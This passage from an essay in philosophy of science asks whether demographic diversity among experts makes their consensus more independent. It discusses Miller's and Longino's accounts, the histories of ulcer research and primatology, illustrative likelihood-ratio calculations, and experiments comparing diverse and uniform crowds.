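The 99 per cent figure depends on everyone already leaning strongly towards the claim, and it doesn't show how often biases line up that way. If a coin toss decided the direction of each group's bias, three groups would all lean towards a given claim one time in eight, and twenty groups about one time in a million. Solomon's objection is therefore strongest in fields where a few influences dominate. The religious example is also less accidental than it looks, since several of these religions share scriptures.

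### What happened with stomach ulcers

Miller's main example is the belief, prevalent for about thirty years from the mid-1950s, that excess acid causes stomach ulcers. The major cause is a bacterium. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with it and then cured himself with antibiotics to persuade other doctors, and he and Robin Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005. Miller gives several reasons why the mistake lasted. An influential 1954 study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer had seemed to refute the bacterial theory. The theory's supporters had lower status and worked on the margins of the field. Accepted physiology suggested that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Drug companies had no interest in a single course of antibiotics that would replace years of antacids.

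Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) revised part of this story in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained "acid" or a word that includes it. Researchers had apparently given up on bacteria before Palmer published, so his study can at most have reassured them. Radomski and colleagues describe other reasons for the bacterial theory's decline. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not reproduce their results. Surgeons had found that cutting a nerve that controls acid secretion seemed to cure ulcers. Doctors also increasingly blamed stress, especially after ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War.

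The correction weakens one of Miller's factors but adds several more, so it supports Solomon's view that unrelated influences can combine to sustain an error. It also shows that many of these influences were real evidence rather than biases, such as a failed replication and an operation that seemed to work. This evidence came from different specialities, and it led researchers away from the right answer. They did not agree on one alternative, since by about 1950 many thought that acid, stress and inborn weakness acted together, but they all ignored bacteria. A more demographically varied profession might have questioned this sooner, but neither history gives direct evidence that it would have. Miller does identify one social difference, the low standing of the bacterial theory's supporters, but it concerns who gets a hearing.

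### Why varied people are a poor sign of varied evidence

Miller concludes that Goldman and Tucker were using proxies. Both value separate or dissimilar people only because they assume that such people will usually reach their beliefs in different ways.

Different groups of experts sometimes use different evidence, methods or standards. Miller notes that when courts consider whether a product has harmed many people, epidemiologists contribute studies of humans and toxicologists contribute studies of animals. He also notes that each field has its own journals and societies. In the nineteenth century, French physicists favoured abstract mathematics, while English physicists favoured mechanical models. The sociologist Harry Collins found that American and Italian physicists interpreted data on gravitational waves by different standards.

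Nationality was informative in the last two cases because it correlated with differences in scientific tradition. It is much less informative when people of many nationalities trained in the same departments and use the same datasets.

Miller concludes that social difference is a proxy for varied evidence but "not good enough", because different groups and disciplines do not always use different methods and evidence. He therefore makes varied evidence a separate condition. This condition is consilience, the agreement of different lines of evidence on one conclusion. For example, if several types of microscope show the same pattern in a sample, the pattern is unlikely to come from a fault in one instrument. Consilience is apparent when all the existing evidence seems to support the claim and the experts have not ignored or suppressed any evidence that seems to contradict it.

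Miller requires only apparent consilience because experts don't agree on how to establish real consilience. In medicine, many researchers rank randomised trials above observational studies, but they apply the ranking differently and can draw different conclusions from the same body of evidence. Weighing evidence takes judgement, and he thinks a person's judgement depends partly on their discipline, culture and social background. This is his first reason why an outsider must also consider who is judging the evidence.

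### The tobacco case

Others think a condition on evidence is enough. Miller reports that the philosopher Jacob Stegenga would ask whether a consensus is based on all the available evidence, assessed by several criteria, with limits on how freely people can interpret it. Stegenga accepts that social diversity tends to go with wider evidence and more criteria, but he denies that such diversity is necessary in principle and thinks that too much of it loosens the constraints on interpretation.

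Miller answers with a thought experiment. Suppose scientists agree that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. Epidemiological studies find no significant link, chemical studies suggest that smoke becomes less dangerous in open air, and the studies seem to share no doubtful assumption. Then scientists learn that tobacco companies supported all of the studies, directly or indirectly. Knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the consensus, because the companies may have created that consensus. Miller concludes that varied evidence is not enough, and that those who agree should include researchers from the public and private sectors, people with different financial ties, and both smokers and non-smokers.

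A calculation with invented figures shows how much the discovery matters. Suppose there are four studies of different types, each with a 90 per cent chance of finding no harm if passive smoking is harmless and a 20 per cent chance if it is harmful. Let f be the chance that the funder made sure of the results whatever the truth. The likelihood ratio of four findings of no harm is then

(f + (1 − f) × 0.9⁴) / (f + (1 − f) × 0.2⁴)

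| Chance that the funder fixed the results | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 410 |
| 1 per cent | 57 |
| 10 per cent | 6.8 |
| 50 per cent | 1.7 |
| 100 per cent | 1 |

Even a 1 per cent suspicion removes most of the support, and more studies with the same funding would not restore it. At a suspicion of 10 per cent, ten unanimous studies have a ratio of only 4.1, because ten honest studies would probably have included at least one that found harm. One agreeing study that the funder could not influence, added to the original four, would raise the ratio from 6.8 to 31.

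Miller is right that someone who looked only at the studies' methods and results would miss this. But funding is not a demographic category. If the tobacco companies had paid equal numbers of men and women from forty countries, the figures in the table would be the same. If men from one country had done all the work with money from unconnected public sources, there would be much less reason for suspicion. Smoking is a personal trait, but it matters here because it could affect what a researcher wants to believe about it.

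Stegenga's side could also say that four studies with the same funder were not really varied evidence. In *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2024), Miller allows that the consilience in his example may be merely apparent, but replies that "social diversity, or awareness of lack thereof" is still necessary for discovering this. Miller concedes a good deal by including awareness, because an outsider can be aware of researchers' financial ties whatever the make-up of the group. His example does show that the social origin of evidence must be checked separately from whether the evidence agrees.

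### The comparison with randomised trials

Miller's other argument for social diversity is that it guards against influences nobody has thought of. An outsider who suspects that tobacco funding biases research can look for researchers without it, but can't deliberately seek out researchers who are free of a bias nobody has identified. Miller thinks that the more diverse a consensus is, the less likely such a bias is to affect it. He compares this to randomised clinical trials, which control for unknown differences between patients as well as known ones.

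In a simple randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the drug and which get a placebo. The assignment doesn't depend on a patient's age, diet or genes, so in a large trial any hidden trait will be about equally common in both groups. If the patients on the drug then do better, a hidden trait is unlikely to be the reason.

Nobody randomly assigns experts to methods, teachers or funders. Choosing experts by gender and nationality is more like making sure a trial has enough women and older patients, which balances those traits and any others that correlate with them. Suppose that 80 per cent of the men and 80 per cent of the women in a field learned the same flawed method. About 80 per cent of any panel will have learned it, whether the panel is all male or evenly mixed. Choosing members at random would not help either, because a random sample reproduces whatever the field has in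 common.

The comparison is stronger if the hidden influence differs between demographic groups. If 90 per cent of the men but only 30 per cent of the women had learned the flawed method, replacing an all-male panel with an evenly mixed one would cut the expected share of members who had learned it from 90 to 60 per cent. Diversity can protect somewhat against unknown influences, though nobody can tell in advance how much. A closer equivalent of a trial would be to assign researchers to datasets or methods at random and see whether they still reached the same conclusion.

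Gender is plausibly such a difference when the question is about gender. Miller expects people's views on such questions to depend partly on their own gender, so he wants any consensus on them to include both men and women. His reasoning is the same as in the tobacco case, except that the trait that might produce the belief is demographic.

Miller uses the idea of luck to extend the argument to other subjects. Scientists who accept a theory only because nobody thought of a better rival are lucky if it turns out to be true. Citing Longino, Intemann and histories of gender bias in science, he argues that a more diverse community considers more alternatives. He places the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that diversity matters only in the biological and social sciences. That seems hasty when an outsider is deciding how much weight to give a particular consensus, because the weight depends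 on how much diversity matters in that field.

### Miller's view in 2024

In the 2024 book, Miller keeps the three conditions and wants a consensus to be "socially diverse in relevant ways". He compares his account with that of the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, who in 2019 proposed a list of questions to ask about a scientific community. Several concern its methods, range of ideas and openness to dissent, and another concerns its diversity in age, gender, race, ethnicity, sexuality and country of origin. Miller had earlier objected to accounts that judge a consensus by the process behind it, because a good process can have a bad outcome. He now considers the two approaches complementary, since anyone applying them will look at many of the same facts.

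He also answers the objection that social diversity is only a means to cognitive diversity, which a uniform group could get by learning several methods. He says this is often impractical, because people from different backgrounds go to different colleges, which teach different skills, and a uniform group may not realise what it is missing. This is a reasonable argument about how to build a research community, but it is less useful to an outsider judging a consensus. The outsider would again be inferring varied methods from varied people, the step Miller found unreliable in 2013.

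Another argument in the book comes from the philosopher Menachem Fisch, who holds that insiders cannot fully criticise the standards their own criticism depends on. They need a trusted outsider who works within a different conceptual framework, though this person might share their gender and nationality. Fisch's outsider is also hard to reconcile with social calibration, which requires those who agree to share basic assumptions, so the outsider may not count as a member of a consensus despite being able to test it.

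Miller's examples from the COVID-19 pandemic make a better case for some kinds of social variety. In early 2020 the British government's expert advisers agreed that lockdowns would be ineffective and impractical in the UK. Two parliamentary committees later criticised the government for not questioning this advice. They saw signs of groupthink in how little attention ministers and advisers had paid to approaches in other countries. Experts from those countries might have brought evidence that the British advisers lacked. Miller also suggests that people who use public transport know better than health experts who travel by car which restrictions on buses and trains are realistic. In these examples, where people live or how they travel affects what they have been able to observe.

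## Whether social position shapes what researchers assume

Miller's pandemic examples concern what people have been able to observe. Several feminist philosophers of science argue that social position also affects what people assume when they interpret shared evidence. If they are right, a diverse group can be useful even when all its members rely on the same dataset. Suppose ten doctors take a shadow on a scan for a tumour because they all assume that patients keep still in the scanner. An eleventh, who has a condition that makes it hard to lie still, may ask whether the patient moved and order a second scan.

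### Assumptions that nobody notices

Data support a claim only through background assumptions that connect the two, which researchers often leave unstated. Schroeder, in *Diversifying science*, gives an example from Greenpoint and Williamsburg in New York, where the US Environmental Protection Agency was using a model with mistaken assumptions about what residents ate. Residents knew that some of their neighbours fished for food, and they challenged the model. The agency then collected dietary information that it would not otherwise have sought and that proved critical to its assessment.

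Helen Longino built an account of scientific objectivity around the assumptions researchers make in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990). Bueter explains the reasoning in *Feminist Philosophy of Science* (2024). Scientists test a hypothesis by working out what they should observe if it is true, which also requires assumptions about their instruments, methods and related theories. If the prediction fails, the fault may lie in one of these assumptions rather than in the hypothesis. Assumptions also determine which data researchers regard as relevant. The data alone do not settle which assumptions to use, so researchers rely on what they already believe, which sometimes includes social stereotypes.

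Researchers are likely to bring up an assumption in argument if only some of them hold it, but may never mention one they all share. *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage* (Jeong, 2024) quotes Longino as saying that shared assumptions "acquire an invisibility that renders them unavailable for criticism". They become visible when someone who does not hold them explains the same data in another way.

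Longino treats objectivity as a matter of degree that depends on how well the members of a community criticise one another. She sets four conditions. The community needs places for criticism, such as journals and conferences, and some shared standards for judging it. Members must respond to criticism, and their authority must depend on their qualifications rather than their social group. A field that recruits varied people and then ignores them would not meet these conditions. Longino accepts that even a field that met all four would keep the assumptions of its wider culture.

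Shared assumptions also limit which theories and data are available. Kathleen Okruhlik, another philosopher, pointed out in 1994 that scientists choose the best of the theories on offer, so if all of those are sexist, they will choose a sexist one even if they test carefully. Bueter adds Kevin Elliott and Daniel McKaughan's example of toxicologists who assume that a substance is harmless below a certain dose and so may never study lower doses. All their results will fit the assumption until someone with a different model studies those doses. An outsider could easily mistake ten such studies for ten independent confirmations.

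*Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity* (2009) argues that Longino reduces objectivity to agreement by a community's own standards, which makes her reason for wanting diversity political. This may be a fair complaint about her definition, but critics are useful however she defines objectivity, because a doctor who mistakes a shadow for a tumour is wrong by anyone's standards.

So far the argument would apply to any difference in assumptions, including one between two schools of toxicology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* describes how social position might produce such differences. People with different roles acquire different background knowledge, which can lead them to interpret the same information differently. For example, a man may see a woman's demure smile as flirtatious, while another woman may see it as a polite defence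 against unwanted attention. A researcher studying behaviour in offices or bars could build either interpretation into their data.

### Primatology and "man the hunter"

Until the 1970s, according to Bueter, researchers who studied monkeys and apes paid attention almost exclusively to males, especially to how they fought and ranked themselves. Evolutionary theory gave these researchers reasons to expect that males mattered most. Darwin had explained traits such as the peacock's plumage by competition among males and choice by females, and gave more weight to the competition. In 1948 Angus Bateman argued from studies of fruit flies that reproductive success varies much more among males than among females, which gives males more reason to compete. In 1972 Robert Trivers argued that females usually invest more in their offspring and so are less eager to mate. Researchers who expected active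 males and passive females had little reason to watch the females closely. They also tended to generalise from one kind of primate, such as baboons, to all the others and even to humans.

In 1974 Jeanne Altmann criticised how field researchers recorded behaviour. Many did not explain how they chose what to write down, which usually meant they noted as much as they could of whatever they saw. Altmann called this ad libitum sampling and warned that it favours whatever strikes the observer as important. Her alternatives included focal sampling, in which the observer watches a particular animal or group for a set time and records actions chosen in advance.

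Other primatologists, including Sarah Hrdy and Linda Fedigan, widened the range of behaviour that the field studied to include competition between females, females' mating with many males, males' dealings with infants and cooperation among males. Their observations contradicted the belief that females were passive and unimportant to the group's social life. The work also led to new hypotheses, such as Hrdy's suggestion that mating with several males may protect a female's infants, because a male is less likely to kill an infant that could be his own.

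An observer's habits can distort a record. Suppose that a troop has 100 contests between males and 100 between females, and that observers who expect males to compete notice 90 of the contests between males but only 30 of those between females. Their notes will then contain 90 contests between males out of 120, or 75 per cent. Ten more observers with the same habits would get the same result. An observer with the opposite habits would record 30 and 90. The difference would reveal that something was wrong, and pooling the two observers' notes would give the correct figure of 50 per cent. But focal sampling, with equal time spent watching each animal, would also give about 50 per cent, whatever the observers' habits.

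The other case is the origin of human tool use. Anthropologists traditionally held that men developed tools to hunt large animals. In the 1970s, anthropologists including Sally Slocum, Nancy Tanner and Adrienne Zihlman challenged this account and put women's gathering at the centre of human evolution. On the rival theory, women invented tools to gather, prepare and store food because pregnancy and feeding children put them under greater nutritional stress. Its supporters drew attention to wooden tools as well as stone ones. Wood rots, so a shortage of ancient wooden tools is weak evidence that nobody used them.

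Longino discussed this case with Ruth Doell in 1983. Longino argued that the existence of a rival theory showed how far the old one had depended on assumptions about what the tools were for and who used them, not that the new theory was better. Both theories also relied on the assumption that early humans divided work between the sexes along lines familiar today.

Later finds have cast doubt on that assumption too. In 2020 Randall Haas and colleagues reported a burial in Peru, about 9,000 years old, of a woman with what appeared to be a set of hunting tools. Bueter notes that this evidence also needs interpretation. The tools might have had another use, the woman might have been the wife of an important hunter, or female hunters might have been rare. Schroeder adds that some anthropologists assumed sturdier skeletons were male, so they would have mistaken any sturdily built women buried with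 weapons for men.

Primatologists gained better methods and observations that contradicted the earlier view. In the debate over tools, by contrast, the critics mainly showed that researchers had been too confident, which is also useful to an outsider who had relied on their agreement.

### What the cases leave open

These histories show that a shared assumption can affect what researchers record or how they interpret it, and that challenges from other people can lead to new data or hypotheses. The histories cannot show how often this happens, because philosophers chose them as examples of successful criticism. An estimate would also have to count fields that admitted women but kept their old assumptions, and fields in which men found the mistake. Bueter acknowledges that theories in physics, chemistry and mathematics do not usually contain gender stereotypes, so any effect of gender there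 would have to work in some other way. Records of what women and men in many fields choose to study can provide better evidence of frequency than a few histories.

It is also hard to tell what caused the changes, because women were entering these fields, feminist ideas were spreading and methods were improving at about the same time. Critics such as the philosopher Susan Haack see science as self-correcting, and on this view the changes required neither women nor feminism. Bueter replies that this is possible in theory, but that researchers in several disciplines began to abandon sexist frameworks at roughly the same time, during the women's movement of the 1960s and 1970s. She finds it implausible that this was a coincidence.

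The timing is good evidence that the movement contributed, but much weaker evidence of how, because the movement brought both more women and more feminist ideas into universities. Researchers of any gender or politics could adopt Altmann's sampling methods. In medicine, researchers had often tested treatments only on men and applied the results to everyone. Activists and scholars in the women's health movement objected, and in 1993 a US law required clinical trials funded by the National Institutes of Health to include women. Women's criticism probably mattered a great deal, but once the law was in force, an all-male research team could collect the missing data.

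Schroeder notes that not all women have feminist views and that other people can have them, but thinks such views are unlikely to become influential in a field without a critical mass of women. More women might make a field less sexist for several reasons. Women may be the only people able to spot certain assumptions, or may spot them more often. They may need numbers before they have the power to push back. Men may also notice their own assumptions more when women are present. Schroeder's argument works with any of these explanations, but they have different implications for using the share of women as a proxy. If women notice more, each additional woman makes it more likely that somebody has seen a given problem, whereas if the obstacle is power, a few more women may make no difference until there are enough to push back.

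### Experience, values and standpoints

The uncertainty about causes matters because philosophers disagree about which kind of diversity helps. Kristen Intemann discussed the diversity component of a US National Science Foundation funding criterion in *Why Diversity Matters* (2009), and took up this disagreement in *25 Years of Feminist Empiricism and Standpoint Theory* (2010). Longino mainly wants a community whose members have different values, whereas Intemann gives priority to differences in social position because these bring different experiences. She argues that members of marginalised groups are more likely to have had experiences that reveal assumptions the powerful have kept hidden.

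Bueter thinks a research community should have diversity in both values and experiences. One researcher may doubt a theory that treats economic inequality as natural because of a political commitment to equality, and another because they have been poor and found that hard work did not get them out of poverty. Values and experiences are correlated, but only loosely. Bueter imagines two gay people who grow up in the same disapproving society. One supports adoption by gay couples, while the other has absorbed the common belief that children do best with a mother and a father.

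Intemann and Longino also differ over the role of values in science. In Longino's account, any unusual values may help expose a hidden assumption. The philosopher Dan Hicks objected in 2011 that a community would then have reason to encourage Nazi scientists for the sake of diversity. Intemann avoids this problem by holding that feminist values are better justified than sexist ones and can therefore count as good reasons in science. Bueter, who shares those values, replies that people who do not share them will regard the resulting science as biased. She would keep a range of values to help find errors, but require all participants to accept in good faith that everyone has equal standing.

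For an outsider judging agreement among experts, Intemann seems right to emphasise experience, because someone who has been poor may have evidence that an assumption is false. Longino's position on values is safer. If everyone in a field has the same politics, whether feminist or anti-feminist, their politics might explain their agreement on a political question, and Aviezer Tucker's test excludes that kind of shared trait.

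Intemann draws on standpoint theory, which holds that people in subordinate positions can have an advantage in understanding some subjects. In *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003), Wylie says everyone in the debate agrees that a viable version of the theory must not assume that all members of a group share an essential nature, or that belonging to an oppressed group automatically makes a person know more. Critics nevertheless often take the theory to mean that women know better because they are women. Wylie distinguishes a social location, which people occupy, from a standpoint, which they achieve by thinking critically about how that location affects what they and others know. Sandra Harding, another leading standpoint theorist, wrote in 1995 that men too can learn to start their thinking from women's lives.

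If a standpoint has to be achieved, counting the women or nationalities on a panel cannot show how many members have one. The count still has some value if, as Wylie thinks, social location affects knowledge even without a standpoint. But she leaves open which features of a person's location matter to a particular inquiry, and she warns against assuming that gender is always the most important.

Not everyone accepts that a standpoint must be achieved. Liam Kofi Bright worries that an elite will decide what counts as an achievement and exclude people who lack the approved beliefs. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, defends the requirement because a critical standpoint, on this view, is a way of interpreting marginalised people's beliefs, not of accepting them uncritically. Whoever is right about the theory, Bright's worry would apply to choosing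 panel members for their standpoint, because organisers who admitted only people with the right kind of political awareness would be selecting them partly for agreement.

Jeong distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the claimed advantage. In the strong version, people from subordinate groups who have achieved a standpoint are better inquirers across a whole subject, provided they have the same money and training as others. In the weak version, they can see or do some things that others cannot. For example, a low-caste Indian woman might understand especially well why women like her struggle to get public relief after a disaster, without being better at development studies in general. Jeong regards the weak version as trivial as a separate theory of why science needs more women. The weak version is still enough for Longino's purposes, since a critic may need to notice only one thing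 that everyone else has missed.

### Can researchers learn another group's view?

If men can learn to start from women's lives, perhaps scientists can acquire other missing perspectives without changing who they are. Collins and colleagues call this virtual diversity and want it to become a norm of science. It rests on interactional expertise, the ability to speak a group's specialist language fluently after long immersion in its conversation. People with this ability understand a practice well enough to judge it soundly, even if they cannot carry it out. Technical managers, for example, often direct work they could not do themselves.

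Collins and colleagues give the example of a toxicologist who wants to know whether farmworkers are in danger when they spray powerful herbicides. Laboratory tests can show how poisonous a herbicide is, but the danger also depends on conditions in the field, such as whether workers can bear to wear protective clothing in hot weather. The workers know this, and a toxicologist who spends enough time talking with them can learn it. Collins and colleagues compare the toxicologist to a male gynaecologist. They argue that scientists usually have to learn this way, because science could never train and recruit a member of every group with relevant experience.

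They also describe an imitation game that tests whether someone has succeeded. An outsider tries to pass as a member of a group in conversation, while a demanding judge from the group tries to tell the outsider from a real member. A toxicologist who could pass as a farmworker would have shown some understanding of farm work. Counting the nationalities on a panel does not test for that kind of understanding.

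The proposal works best when scientists already suspect that a group knows something useful. A toxicologist who has never wondered whether workers follow the instructions on the label has no reason to ask. Longino's argument is about assumptions that nobody has noticed, and a farmworker in the room can object to those without waiting to be invited. The proposal could also make scientists' judgments less independent. Collins and colleagues suggest that one or two "ambassadors" could learn another group's way of thinking and represent it to their colleagues, but if fifty scientists rely on the same ambassador, any misunderstanding by the ambassador will affect them all.

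Critics have mostly raised other objections. Some say scientists who tried to speak for the public in the past misjudged how frustrated people were and undervalued what non-scientists could contribute. In *Can democracy save children's lives?*, Laurent argues that the proposal separates questions of knowledge too sharply from questions of politics. Drawing on South Africa's AIDS policy and the COVID-19 pandemic, Laurent says virtual diversity will improve expertise and public trust only if it includes ways of building legitimacy.

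In their reply, Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2025) write that both sides think virtual diversity would be good if it could work. Imitation games could help settle whether it can, at least for particular groups of scientists.

### Criticism and independence

Jeong separates two ways a varied membership might help science. First, members' biases differ, so they are less likely to push everyone towards the same conclusion. Tucker's test and Miller's requirement of social diversity rely on this effect, which bears directly on independence. Second, the group as a whole can draw on more data and notice more assumptions. Most of Longino's argument is of this kind, and it requires members to talk to each other, which tends to make their judgements less independent.

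A group can therefore become more accurate and less independent at the same time. Suppose that 20 experts each estimate a quantity, that their errors have a variance of 100, and that the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.5. A new colleague then persuades them to replace a false assumption with a better one. The variance of their errors falls to 40, but the correlation rises to 0.7 because they have all made the same change.

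| | Before the criticism | After the criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each expert's error | 100 | 40 |
| Correlation between errors | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Variance of the average's error | 52.5 | 28.6 |
| Effective number of experts | 1.9 | 1.4 |

With these invented figures, the new colleague makes the average much more reliable than before. But the 20 experts are now equivalent to fewer independent experts than they were.

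Social position can also increase independence directly by giving people access to different data. Schroeder doubts that a man could have formed the relationships with women and children that the anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes relied on for her research in Brazil. Jeong cites the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch, who could explain things that European and American economists could not, partly because he could collect data on Argentina and wanted to. An outsider can check for such differences by looking at where the data came from.

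Even without new data, a claim that has survived criticism deserves more trust than one that nobody has challenged. Goldman made a similar point about experts who agree with a colleague only after looking for objections. The likelihood ratio for a claim that survives a critic's scrutiny is

(1 − f) / (1 − d)

where d is the chance that the critic would have defeated the claim if it were false, and f is the chance that they would have defeated it if it were true. Suppose that f is 5 per cent. A critic who shares the field's assumptions might have only a 10 per cent chance of defeating a false claim, which gives a ratio of 1.06, so their failure to do so means almost nothing. For a critic with different assumptions and a 60 per cent chance, the ratio is 2.4. A second critic who would catch exactly the same faults adds nothing. One who looks for different faults, and is just as good at finding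 them, raises the combined ratio to 5.6.

These figures assume that members of the field listen to criticism. If they ignored the more effective critic half the time, d would fall to 30 per cent, f to 2.5 per cent, and the ratio from 2.4 to 1.4. Longino's conditions on responding to criticism and giving people equal authority therefore matter to outsiders as well as to the critics. A membership list can show that a field includes people who might have objected, but not whether they examined the claim or what happened if they did object.

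## Experiments comparing diverse and uniform groups

Experimenters can give the same task to a diverse group and a uniform one, a comparison that the history of a field such as primatology doesn't allow. In some experiments, people answer alone and the researchers average their answers. These experiments bear directly on independence, because the participants can't influence each other and averaging removes only the errors they don't share. In other experiments, people trade, talk or work together, so a diverse group may do better for reasons unrelated to independence.

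### Averaging the answers of people who never meet

De Oliveira and Nisbett (2018), in *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds*, compared diverse and homogeneous crowds in simulations and seven survey studies. According to the University of Michigan press release *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (2018), the tasks included predicting the points teams would score in a football game between rivals, the votes presidential candidates would receive, and other people's opinions on political statements and ratings of two dozen books. The researchers averaged the answers of eight randomly selected people at a time to form crowds that were either socially mixed or uniform. The mixed crowds were sometimes more accurate, but usually by a small margin.

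De Oliveira and Nisbett identify three conditions for a small mixed crowd to beat a uniform one. Social identity must predict people's judgements, its effect must be at least moderate, and the social groups' average answers must fall on opposite sides of the truth. The surveys suggested that real tasks rarely meet all three.

An example with invented figures shows why each condition matters. Suppose the true value is 100 and there are two social groups. Within each group, individual answers vary around the group's average with a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of answers fall within 20 of that average. A uniform crowd has eight people from one group, and a mixed crowd has four from each. The table gives the average distance between a crowd's answer and the true value.

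| Average answers of the two groups | Error of uniform crowds | Error of mixed crowds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 98 and 102 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| 90 and 110 | 10.5 | 5.6 |
| 110 and 130 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Mixing helps a lot only when the groups average 90 and 110. If they average 98 and 102, the gap between them is tiny compared with the differences between individuals. If they average 110 and 130, both groups guess too high, so a mixed crowd does better than one group and worse than the other.

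Experiments with small crowds may understate how much diversity improves a large consensus. With thousands of people, individual errors would almost cancel out, leaving mainly the error shared within each group. If the true value were 100 and two groups averaged 98 and 102, a uniform crowd would be wrong by about 2 and an evenly mixed one by almost nothing. A weak group effect can therefore matter when a whole profession agrees, provided that the groups err in opposite directions.

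Most people expect socially diverse crowds to be more accurate than uniform ones. In the poster *Overestimating the wisdom of socially diverse crowds*, the same two researchers asked people which kind of crowd would best predict an Ohio primary election, a football game and attendance at a festival concert. The diverse crowd was the choice of 58, 56 and 84 per cent, respectively. Only 10 to 18 per cent correctly answered that the two kinds would do about equally well. Participants also guessed how each social group had answered, such as Ohio State and Michigan fans for the game, and overestimated how much identity had affected the answers.

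The researchers then ran a simulation that treated these guesses as real answers. Mixed crowds did about as well as uniform ones on the election and the game, and their error on the concert was about a quarter lower. Even if people's stereotypes had been accurate, mixing the crowd would have helped with only one of the three subjects. People seem to assume that if groups think differently, mixing them improves the answer, without checking whether the groups' errors would cancel.

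Accuracy is an indirect sign of independence because it also depends on individual ability. Baars looked at correlations instead, in a student thesis with 162 participants. Groups that varied in one demographic characteristic at a time did not have significantly lower correlations than uniform groups. A study of that size could easily miss a small effect, but its finding agrees with the results on accuracy.

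These tasks were a fair test of whether identity biases judgement, since football fans and party supporters have obvious reasons to favour their own side. But the groups had much less chance to contribute different evidence. Hardly anyone knows something about a football game because of their gender or ethnicity, whereas a farmworker may know how people really use a herbicide. According to the University of Michigan, Nisbett cautioned that the findings do not mean social factors never correlate with judgement. The findings do make it hard to assume such a correlation without checking.

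### Varying the method instead of the people

Experiments can also leave the demographic mix to chance and vary how people think. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* (Keck and Tang, 2020) reports three experiments that did this. Some participants were randomly assigned to rely on intuition, with only seven or ten seconds per question. Others had unlimited time and had to think carefully about their reasons and ignore their first impressions. A control group received no instructions about how to think.

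In the first experiment, 152 people estimated the dates of 40 historical events. In the second, 98 people gave probabilities for the results of 48 matches at the 2018 football World Cup, and the researchers compared these with the probabilities implied by betting odds. In the third, 3,695 people each estimated one person's weight from a photograph. The table shows the average errors of the largest crowds the researchers could form in each experiment.

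| Task and crowd size | All analytical | All intuitive | No instructions | Half analytical, half intuitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates, 48 people (years) | 87.7 | 82.0 | 78.6 | 52.3 |
| Matches, 31 people (percentage points) | 15.9 | 14.3 | 15.7 | 10.5 |
| Weights, 30 people (pounds) | 27.2 | 33.5 | 28.8 | 19.8 |

The mixed crowds had about a quarter to a third less error than the best of the other crowds, although their members were not better judges. In the weight experiment, a typical intuitive guess was off by 39 pounds and a typical analytical one by 32, yet replacing half of the analytical guesses with intuitive ones made the crowd more accurate. Keck and Tang warn that mixing the two would probably fail on tasks such as formal logic, where intuition may be too unreliable to help.

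Lower error correlation, which Keck and Tang measured in the first two experiments, probably explains the improvement. For the dates, the average correlation was −0.03 between an analytical and an intuitive judge, compared with 0.18 between two analytical judges, 0.07 between two intuitive ones and 0.16 between two people without instructions. For the matches, it was 0.41 between an analytical and an intuitive judge, compared with 0.79, 0.83 and 0.90 for the other pairs, in the same order.

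The match figures also show that a lot of correlation can remain after a successful change of method. By the formula for the effective number of experts, 31 analytical forecasters were equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. A crowd of 31 split between the two methods was equivalent to about 1.6, because half of the pairs in it still used the same method. The other pairs also had a good deal in common, presumably because all the forecasters had heard much the same things about the teams.

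Keck and Tang contrast their results with those of De Oliveira and Nisbett, and suggest that demographic differences often do not come with differences in thinking. The contrast is instructive but not quite fair, because Keck and Tang used instructions and time limits to push people towards opposite ways of thinking, while De Oliveira and Nisbett studied existing social groups. Experts who choose their own methods may differ less than Keck and Tang's participants did. However, Keck and Tang assigned the methods at random, which is rare in this field, so the fall in correlation was probably caused by the methods rather than by some other difference between the people.

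In *Genetically-diverse crowds are wiser*, Barneron, Yaniv and colleagues (2024) studied twins, who are unusually alike. The twins came from an Israeli research project, and each guessed alone how many sweets were in each of nine jars shown in photographs. One study had 316 participants with an average age of about 12, and the other had 286 with an average age of about 16. The researchers then averaged the guesses of pairs of participants, who were either twins from the same family or unrelated.

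When the twins were identical, unrelated pairs were more accurate than twin pairs by 0.11 standard deviations in both studies. For non-identical twins, Barneron and colleagues found no significant difference, whether or not the twins were the same sex. They conclude that genetic diversity makes people's judgements more independent, but the evidence for this is modest. In the first study, the result for identical twins only just reached significance, and unrelated pairs were also more accurate than same-sex non-identical twins, by 0.06 standard deviations. In the second study, the same-sex non-identical twins were more accurate than the unrelated pairs by 0.09.

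The non-identical twins are more relevant to demographic diversity. They were the same age and grew up in the same family, yet pairing them with strangers produced no clear gain. Their common background apparently did little to make their errors similar on this task. But guessing sweets relies on perception, and families are more likely to pass on errors about subjects they discuss.

### Markets with less copying

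People who can see what others think may copy them, which makes their errors more alike even if they began with different views. Demographic diversity could reduce this copying without giving the group any new information. *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* (Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2019) discusses a 2014 experiment on this by Levine and colleagues.

Levine and colleagues randomly assigned participants in Southeast Asia and North America to artificial markets whose traders were either ethnically mixed or all of one ethnicity. Everyone had all the information needed to calculate the assets' value, and the researchers tested each person's ability to do so before trading began. The traders sat together briefly in a room before the market opened, but during trading they could not see each other and communicated only by buying and selling.

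In both regions, the mixed markets set more accurate prices and were less prone to bubbles, in which prices rise far above what the assets are worth. Differences in individual ability did not explain this. According to Steel and colleagues, Levine's team thought that people put more trust in the decisions of those who seem similar to them. Traders in uniform markets were more likely than those in mixed markets to take a high price paid by someone else as a sign of the asset's true value, and to overlook their own calculation that the buyer had paid too much.

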